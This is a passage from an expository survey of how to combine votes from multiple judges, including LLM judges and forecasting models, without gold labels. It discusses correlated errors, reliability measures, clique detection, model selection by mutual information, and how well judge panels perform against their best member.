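Choosing programs from different groups, without any gold labels, did about as well as choosing them by true accuracy, and it always beat the majority vote of all the programs. Weighting all the programs with the new method did better still, with errors of 1.6, 2.3 and 1.8 percent.

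Other methods allow for more complicated patterns of agreement. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) uses neural networks and shows that one with a single hidden unit is equivalent to Dawid and Skene's model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes move together, and lets that term depend on the true answer. Compared with a weighted vote that assumed independence, this raised accuracy with six LLM judges from 82 to 90 percent on relevance, from 72 to 79 percent on toxicity and from 61 to 68 percent on summaries.

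Medical researchers have similar models for diagnostic tests. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, the most widely used ones either add terms for the dependence between tests or assume that a hidden trait of the patient affects several tests at once.

All these methods need further assumptions, because different explanations can fit the same votes. On the nine-judge panel, one explanation is that the clique is right 60 percent of the time and the other four are each right 80 percent of the time. Another is that the clique is always right, and the other four all rely on a poor source that is right 60 percent of the time, which each copies correctly 80 percent of the time. Both explanations predict the same votes, so no amount of voting data can show which is true.

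A related problem arises in veterinary testing. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) found that adding terms for dependence between tests left more unknowns than the data could determine.

### Reliability and validity

Judges are reliable if they give the same answer to the same question, and valid if that answer is right. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure reliability. Kappa, which machine-learning researchers use to prune ensembles, compares the agreement between two judges with what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha does something similar for any number of judges, even if some skip questions or answer on a numerical scale:

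α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Kappa and alpha are both 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the nine-judge panel, both are 1 for the clique and about 0.36 for the independent judges, even though the independent judges are more accurate.

Kohli reports alpha and accuracy for nine LLM judges on three sets of questions. Alpha was almost the same on all three, at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58, but the majority vote's accuracy was 72, 78 and 89 percent. Most of the difference in accuracy could not have been seen from alpha alone.

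Low reliability limits validity, much as a wide spread limits the accuracy of numerical forecasts. If two judges disagree on 32 percent of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average accuracy can't be above 84 percent.

Members can also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. A doctor who often differs from colleagues may be using a stricter definition of the disease, and the gold label then depends on whose definition is right.

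### What a large majority is worth

The size of a majority can also be evidence that a single answer is correct. People trust a 9–0 vote more than a 5–4 vote, and they should if the judges are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, tested how accuracy varies with majority size in nine domains. For each domain, they fitted a curve describing how quickly accuracy rises with the size of the majority, the highest accuracy it can reach, and how large a majority must be to beat chance.

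The next table gives the accuracy of a 75 percent majority and of a unanimous group, calculated from their average estimates for each curve.

| Domain | 75% majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the lengths of sounds and lights | 99% | 100% |
| Diagnosing skin cancer | 86% | 100% |
| Trivia questions | 69% | 100% |
| College basketball | 69% | 73% |
| American football | 67% | 82% |
| Australian football | 69% | 78% |
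| Fantasy football | 49% | 59% |
| Roulette | 50% | 50% |
| Telepathy experiments | 50% | 50% |

A majority of the same size can therefore be almost certain to be right or no better than a coin toss. On trivia questions, majorities of less than about 65 percent were right less often than chance, probably because some questions appealed to common misconceptions.

The curves are estimates, and the raw results sometimes differ from them. For example, when the American football fans all agreed on a game, they were right only about 70 percent of the time, while the curve gives 82 percent.

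A unanimous group can make a wrong prediction without sharing a mistake in judgment. Football fans, for example, can all correctly identify the stronger team and still see it lose. But Lee and Lee suspect herding among the Australian football pundits, who agreed more than their accuracy justified. In fantasy football, large majorities of experts agreed on most comparisons between players, yet even the largest majorities were right only about 60 percent of the time.

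Shared errors weaken unanimity as evidence in the same way. On one set of questions, Kohli found that when all nine LLM judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

### Exposing a clique

A few gold labels can reveal a clique, particularly on questions where groups of members disagree. On the nine-judge panel, the clique disagrees with at least three of the four independent judges on about 34 percent of questions, and it is wrong on about 95 percent of those. In a random sample of five of these questions, the clique would be wrong on most of them about 99.9 percent of the time.

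Gold labels chosen this way can't reveal a mistake that every panel member makes, since it causes no disagreement. Finding such mistakes requires checking some questions at random, including ones on which the panel is unanimous. The labels must also be trustworthy. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that wrongly assuming independence biases accuracy estimates, but that treating an imperfect test as a gold standard is much worse.

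Another approach is to plant errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues' summary task included false summaries, computer-generated to resemble correct ones. If several judges accept the same false summaries, they probably share a blind spot. The errors need to be subtle. The trivia questions in Lee and Lee's study included 24 "catch" questions with obvious answers, which can identify people who aren't paying attention but not people who share a misconception. Even subtle errors only test for the kinds of mistakes their designer thought of.

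Knowing where members come from can help even without gold labels. For example, two medical tests that measure the same substance in the blood are likely to fail on the same patients. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally use such knowledge to decide in advance which tests depend on each other. Climate scientists similarly discount near-duplicate models. If someone learned that the five identical judges shared a source and counted them as one, that judge's mean agreement would be 56 percent, compared with 65 percent for each of the others. Selection by agreement would then correctly rank it last.

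## Can language models be chosen so that their errors differ?

Benchmarks contain thousands of questions with known answers, so researchers can count the mistakes that language models share instead of inferring them from agreement. Models from different companies share many more mistakes than chance would produce. Choosing one model from each company is therefore a less effective way to get different errors than it seems.

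### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
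|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that each model, when it errs, picks at random among the wrong options. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, and most of HuggingFace's have nine.

Other things being equal, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than two models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

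A model's origins can also be hard for outsiders to determine. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, where the other model's answer could reveal the mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes them. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 50, and they give the same wrong answer to 30. Kim and colleagues' measure would be 60 percent (30 of 50), and the broader measure would be 30 percent (30 of 100).

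Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Faulty keys probably explain a little of the link between accuracy and similarity, because they account for a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. They can't explain most of the overlap, since Bradley found that the key was usually right and that every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

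### Similarity between accurate models

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure, κₚ, that accounts for this. Like kappa, κₚ divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but it defines both observed and chance agreement differently.

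A model gives each option in a multiple-choice question some probability. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to those probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same quality would show:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The first term measures agreement on the correct option, and the second measures agreement on the same wrong option.

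Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, κₚ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend.

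Someone who picks the top five models on a leaderboard will therefore tend to get models that fail in similar ways. That can still be a good choice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, they are both wrong on a share of questions equal to

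p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

A pair of more accurate models can share fewer mistakes even if their errors are more correlated. Two models that are each wrong on 30 percent of questions, with an error correlation of r = 0.3, are both wrong on about 15 percent of questions. Two models that are each wrong on 15 percent, with r = 0.6, are both wrong on about 10 percent.

### Do different families help?

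Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave true and false claims to 15 open-weight models from five families, then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to determine whether each model treated each claim as true.

With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 percent for same-family pairs to 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so measuring each pair's shared errors is much more informative than checking who made the models.

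They also describe a way to find some shared errors without gold labels. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check finds those six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true statement, so that model's answers are wrong but consistent.

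After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The check therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, and two models that pass it may still share many.

### Why forecasting errors look so similar

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

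This correlation overstates how much the models copy one another or reason in similar ways. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one model always forecasts 30 percent and another always forecasts 60. Their errors are −0.7 and −0.4 when an event happens, and +0.3 and +0.6 when it doesn't. Both errors are 1 lower when the event happens, so they are perfectly correlated, even though neither model has any information about the events.

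Even random forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Suppose 40 percent of events happen, and two models choose their forecasts at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome contributes 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, to the variance of each model's errors, and the model's own randomness contributes 0.04. The correlation between the two models' errors is 0.24/0.28, or about 0.86, which is higher than Spiro found.

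If the three models are about equally good, a figure of 0.77 still means that averaging them on such questions reduces the variance of their errors by only about 15 percent. Much of the remaining variance may come from uncertainty about the events, which no choice of models can remove.

Spiro does provide other evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community, so a large part of their error was avoidable.

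Spiro also says that correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, citing Mannes and colleagues' work on select crowds. That range is not directly comparable with Spiro's results for models. Mannes and colleagues' data included laboratory estimates and economic forecasts, while Spiro's come from yes-or-no events, where the shared outcome raises the correlation for both people and models. A fair comparison would measure the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions, but Spiro used only the community's combined forecasts.

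Stronger evidence comes from numerical questions with settled answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 when measured with methods that limit the influence of extreme answers.

Those errors also depend on a true value that all the models share, so models that each gave the same estimate for every question would again have perfectly correlated errors. But after the researchers adjusted for how the errors tended to vary with the size of the true answer, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Models from the same family were not noticeably more similar than others. The researchers flagged 5.5 percent of the answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed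 little.

### Choosing a team of forecasting bots

Despite these correlations, a small team of good forecasting models can beat both the best single model and the full crowd. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and make forecasts. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other questions and then tested teams of the top bots on those 99, so it did not choose the teams in hindsight.

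The scores compare a team of bots with the professionals. A score of 0 means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. A team of four scored highest, but the differences between these small teams were well within the noise. Teams of 30 or more, including the full set of 173, were clearly worse.

The weaker bots are the most likely reason. Duplication may also have contributed, because Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots itself and gives its own bots the same prompt to compare their underlying models. The result differs from the earlier analysis of human forecasters on Metaculus, in which no elite group clearly beat the whole community.

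In its main comparison, Metaculus combined the top ten bots into a team, which scored −1.25 against the professionals (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, the bot team had scored −20.03. The best team size may also change as the bots change. In the last quarter of 2024, when there were 44 bots, Metaculus chose a team of just one bot, which scored −8.9.

Another approach is to train a model so that its errors differ from the others'. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about past events. This raised its score on a separate set of Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models, and its forecasts still differed from theirs.

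Mantic then looked for the best average of five forecasts, and found that it used two from the newly trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Removing Grok 4 hurt the ensemble most, because Grok 4 was accurate but less similar to the others. Mantic appears to have chosen this combination on the same questions it used for scoring, so the exact weights are less reliable than the finding that similar models were easy to replace.

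*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses and other research, recommends combining three to seven forecasts from different model families. As evidence, it cites Mantic's result and a leading open-source bot that added Grok because Grok's errors were less correlated with those of the other models. But an ensemble isn't always necessary. In Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds' *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an ensemble from the company Cassi and a single model, Grok 4.20, tied for second place on the benchmark ForecastBench, 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters.

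### Choosing models by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues developed a method that uses past questions to choose models based on both their accuracy and their shared errors. They proved that the k most accurate models form the best group of k when models make independent errors and are right more than half the time, but a different group may be better when errors are correlated.

The method is a greedy search, like those used to prune ensembles of trained models. It starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the correct answer. It measures this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

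If errors follow the same pattern on true and false statements, the gain from adding model j to a group S is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

where I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B. Y is the correct answer, Xⱼ is the new model's answer, and X_S is the list of the group's answers. Eⱼ and E_S record whether the new model and each member of the group are wrong.

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises answers that can already be predicted from the group's. The third adds back information from correlations between errors, which is surprising because correlated errors usually limit an ensemble. The next table shows how the terms work when the group has one model, and both it and the newcomer are right 80 percent of the time.

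| Newcomer | Accuracy term | Overlap term | Error term | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.28 | −1.00 | +0.72 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Never wrong on the same question | 0.28 | −0.03 | +0.07 | 0.32 |

An exact copy adds nothing, as it should, but it would score −0.72 without the error term. The link between the two models' errors in the last row is useful because they are never both wrong, so they must be right whenever they agree.

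Leaving out the error term can make a weak model look better than a strong one. Suppose the first model is right 83 percent of the time. A strong candidate is right 82 percent of the time, and is wrong at the same time as the first model on 11 percent of questions. A weak candidate is right 66 percent of the time, and is wrong at the same time as the first model on 9 percent. With only the first two terms, the weak candidate scores higher, at −0.01 to the strong one's −0.12. With all three terms, the strong candidate scores 0.05 and the weak one 0.01.

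Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on 4,183 medical questions. They turned each into two true-or-false items, one offering the right answer and one a wrong answer, and gave them to 12 models. In one run, the greedy search chose these five:

| Order | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5-chat | 83.1% |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 82.2% |
| 3 | Qwen3-235b | 77.4% |
| 4 | kimi-k2 | 76.3% |
| 5 | Gemini-2.5-flash | 72.9% |

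Choosing models by accuracy alone gave a group whose first four members were all from OpenAI. In the statistical model that Turkmen and colleagues fitted, correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between language models in the same family, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between those in different families. Family was therefore a better guide to which models' errors differ here than in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment.

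Across all runs, the five models chosen by the greedy method averaged a 16.3 percent error rate, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models. A comparison rule that used only the accuracy and overlap terms levelled off at an error rate of around 17.3 percent. By its third choice, it had added GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 67 percent of the time.

The gain from selection was small. GPT-5-chat, the best single model, had an error rate of about 16.9 percent in the run shown above, so adding the next four most accurate models brought no clear benefit. The greedy search improved on GPT-5-chat by roughly half a percentage point. The comparison slightly favours the greedy search because it uses five models, the size at which that search did best.

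Using all 12 models was worse than using the best small group because of how Turkmen and colleagues combined the answers. For each pattern of "true" and "false" answers, their method looks up whether "true" or "false" was more often correct when that pattern appeared in past data. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but 12 can produce 4,096. The method had about 6,700 items for estimation, so many patterns appeared only a few times or never, which left little basis for choosing an answer.

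The same thing happened on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Six models chosen greedily had an error rate of 14.1 percent, while all 13 together had one of about 17.1 percent, worse than the best single model's 15.0 percent. With 13 models, there were 8,192 possible patterns and only 8,000 items to estimate them from. A simple majority vote doesn't need these estimates, so the results are not evidence that extra models would harm every kind of ensemble.

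### When every model is wrong

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a more recent pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although these are no longer the latest either. Chen argues that error correlations between pairs of models are the wrong thing to measure, because they can't show how often every model is wrong on the same question. When that happens, no vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers can be right.

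Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each misses a different one of the other three. In another case, nobody misses the first question, and a different pair misses each of the others. In both cases, each model misses two questions and any two models share exactly one miss, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But all three models miss the same question once in the first case and never in the second.

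Chen found that all 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model of the kind that Turkmen and colleagues used, fitted to the errors of every pair of models, predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but Chen found similar gaps on harder mathematics and on programming. The gap was absent for pairs of models and grew with the size of the pool. Turkmen and colleagues' statistical model fitted their own data well, perhaps because they had only 12 models and used true-or-false questions.

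Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. But when the models had to answer 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Lucky guesses may therefore make models look more complementary on multiple-choice tests than they are in ordinary use.

Chen's results also show that models often have complementary knowledge, but that it is hard to use. On the 330 mathematics problems, the best model was right 83.6 percent of the time, while at least one of the 67 models was right 94.8 percent of the time. Benefiting from this requires knowing which model to believe on each problem. Using 15 models and an easier mix of tests, Chen tested four programs that predict this from the question. The best program captured only about 9 percent of the possible gain.

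Plain voting did worse. Chen tested all 455 possible trios of the 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than its best member on the easier mix and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

If weaker models can make an ensemble less accurate, one alternative is to ask the best model the same question several times and combine its answers. These answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random.

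This idea was a response to an earlier method, Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models each write an answer and another model combines the answers into one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4 Omni.

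Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, introduced Self-MoA, which uses six answers from the best model instead of answers from different models. It scored 65.7 percent on the same test, compared with 59.1 percent for a two-layer mixture of six models. The best of the six scored 53.1 percent on its own, and the other five scored between 25.4 and 43.9 percent, so including them lowered the average quality.

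Li and colleagues then varied the quality and diversity of the answers on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Both helped, but quality mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with gains of about 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7 points on the three tests, compared with 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity.

Mixing did better when the models were closer in quality. On the three tests combined, two mixtures beat repeated answers from the best overall model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. The advantage of repeating also depends on knowing which model to repeat. A small Llama model and a small Qwen model scored 66.4 and 66.2 percent on general knowledge. Combining six answers from Llama gave 71.3 percent, six from Qwen gave 69.0, and three from each gave 70.7. Repeating Llama was best, but the 0.2-point difference between the models' individual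 scores was almost no reason to prefer it. The mixture scored higher than the average of the two single-model results.

Combining a model's repeated answers can only remove errors that vary from one answer to the next. In the Fermi study, repeated estimates from one model varied independently around that model's usual answer to each question, so averaging them did not reduce the error in that usual answer. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

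Chen's newer experiment supports mixing when the models are similarly good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent and compared combinations of three different models with three answers from the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. Mixing was more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, where different models' errors correlated at 0.59, the advantage fell to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

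The formula for averaging numerical estimates shows roughly how much weaker the other models can be. Averaging three answers leaves about 87 percent of a single answer's error variance when the correlation is 0.80, and about 61 percent when it is 0.42. Mixing models would therefore give the lower error if their error variance was less than about 41 percent higher than the best model's. Votes and combined written answers don't follow this formula exactly, but Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a second model to a combination of 30 Qwen answers. Adding Llama, which was as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by about 2 percent, while adding a model about 5 percent worse than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 percent.

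## Do panels of LLM judges beat their best member?

Developers often combine several LLM judges in a panel to grade other models' answers. A panel usually does better than a typical judge, but it often does no better than its best member and sometimes does much worse.

### How a panel grades

Each judge receives a prompt with instructions and the item to grade. It may score a single answer, with or without a reference answer for comparison, or choose the better of two answers. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often show them the same pair in both orders.

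The judges usually reply without seeing each other's verdicts. A program extracts a label or score from each reply, then typically takes the majority label or the average score.

### Replacing one large judge with three small ones

In 2024, the usual judge was a single large model such as GPT-4. This was expensive, and models tend to favour their own answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different developers instead. Their panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

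The paper compared the panel's verdicts with human verdicts on three sets of factual questions, using kappa to measure agreement. It also used the judges to rank chatbots and compared the result with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

| Test | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (kappa) | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
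| TriviaQA (kappa) | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA (kappa) | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| Chatbot ranking (correlation) | 0.817 | 0.883 (Haiku, GPT-3.5) | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests and cost seven to eight times less. It was about equal to its best member on the factual questions and clearly ahead only on the chatbot ranking. But the best member changed from test to test, and someone using the panel didn't need to know which it was.

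GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

The panel also reduced favouritism. On one set of questions, each judge marked its own answers more generously than any other judge did. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in four families of open-weight models. Because a strong family deserves to win often, the study compared how judges from different families rated the same family's answers, instead of counting how often judges preferred their own family's. Judges from all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

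Changing which judges were on the panel changed 18.5 percent of the outcomes, compared with a panel that balanced model families. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4 percent of verdicts, a problem that balancing the families does not address.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Verga and colleagues left the question of how to choose panel members to future work. Kohli studied it with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

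Kohli used 1,000 items from each of the four tests. Three of the tests were about language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it reads two observations and chooses the more plausible explanation of what happened in between. Every item in these three tests had labels from 100 people, and the most common label was the gold label. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two answers.

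| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The second column is the effective number of members, calculated from the average correlation between the judges' errors. The last column comes from simulations. For the inference sets, Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels by how much people disagreed about them, counted how often each judge gave each label at each level, and then simulated the nine votes by drawing each one independently at those rates.

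On MNLI, the panel was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for the average judge. The panel also beat the best judge, Qwen3-32B, by 0.2 points, but that lead means little because it amounts to 2 of the 1,000 votes, and 11 votes were ties that a program broke arbitrarily.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts (29) were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent expected under independence. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1 percent of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

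Five judges were worth an average of 1.96 votes on MNLI, so the other four added only 0.22. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the replies more random had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

### Dropping judges and weighting their votes

On MNLI, the nine-judge panel's accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points when any one of six judges was removed, and fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points when any one of the other three was removed. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most. It was the fifth most accurate judge but made many of the same errors as Claude and GPT-4o.

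The 95 percent confidence interval for that gain was 0.1 to 2.6 points. The evidence is weak because Kohli tried nine removals and scored them on the same items. Removing Gemini also slightly lowered the effective number of votes, so a panel can become more accurate while its errors become more correlated.

Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven. The rule dropped GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, whose errors overlapped less than most judges' with those of the rest of the panel. The stronger models it kept tended to fail on the same hard items.

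Choosing one model per developer also removed little duplication. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the nine votes. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
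|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |

Weighting votes by accuracy could hardly have changed the results on MNLI. The judges' accuracies there ranged from 64 to 72 percent, so their weights were almost equal. The five lowest weights add up to about 3.3 and the four highest to about 2.8, so four judges could never outvote five. Because the weights did little more than break ties, these results are a weak test of weighting in general.

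Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, helped on one test and hurt on two. Weights that accounted for correlations did better on three tests but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

### How well the nine-judge result holds up

Kohli chose the best judge using the same gold labels that measured its accuracy, so that judge's score is probably a little too high. Luck can't explain the whole gap on SNLI, where the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. If nine judges were equally good, the highest score on 1,000 such items would exceed their true accuracy by about 1.7 points at most.

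Still, someone without gold labels would not have known which judge to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI its accuracy was only 68.3 percent, 3.7 points below the panel's. The results show that a good judge can beat a panel, but finding that judge requires some labels from the same task.

Some of the gold labels are also contested. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35 percent of people agreed with the panel's answer on these 51 items, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

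But contested labels don't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also simulated groups of ten human labellers by drawing at random from the 100 human labels for each item. These groups were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the language models.

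The three levels of difficulty are crude, and the simulation would miss items that are easy for people but hard for every language model. On MNLI, difficulty explained 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With ten levels instead of three, it explained 13.5 percent, and a finer measure might explain more. This would help explain why the judges fail together, but the panel is equally unreliable whether the cause is shared training or shared difficulty.

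Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. But their main comparison was with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel, and they also reported every member's results. On factual questions, their panel roughly tied with its best member, as Kohli's did on MNLI. Their three judges were also similar in quality, with kappas between 0.726 and 0.749 on Natural Questions, and a majority vote loses more when one judge is much better than the others.

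### Thirty-two judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the three inference tests with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's measure, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than the original nine models were.

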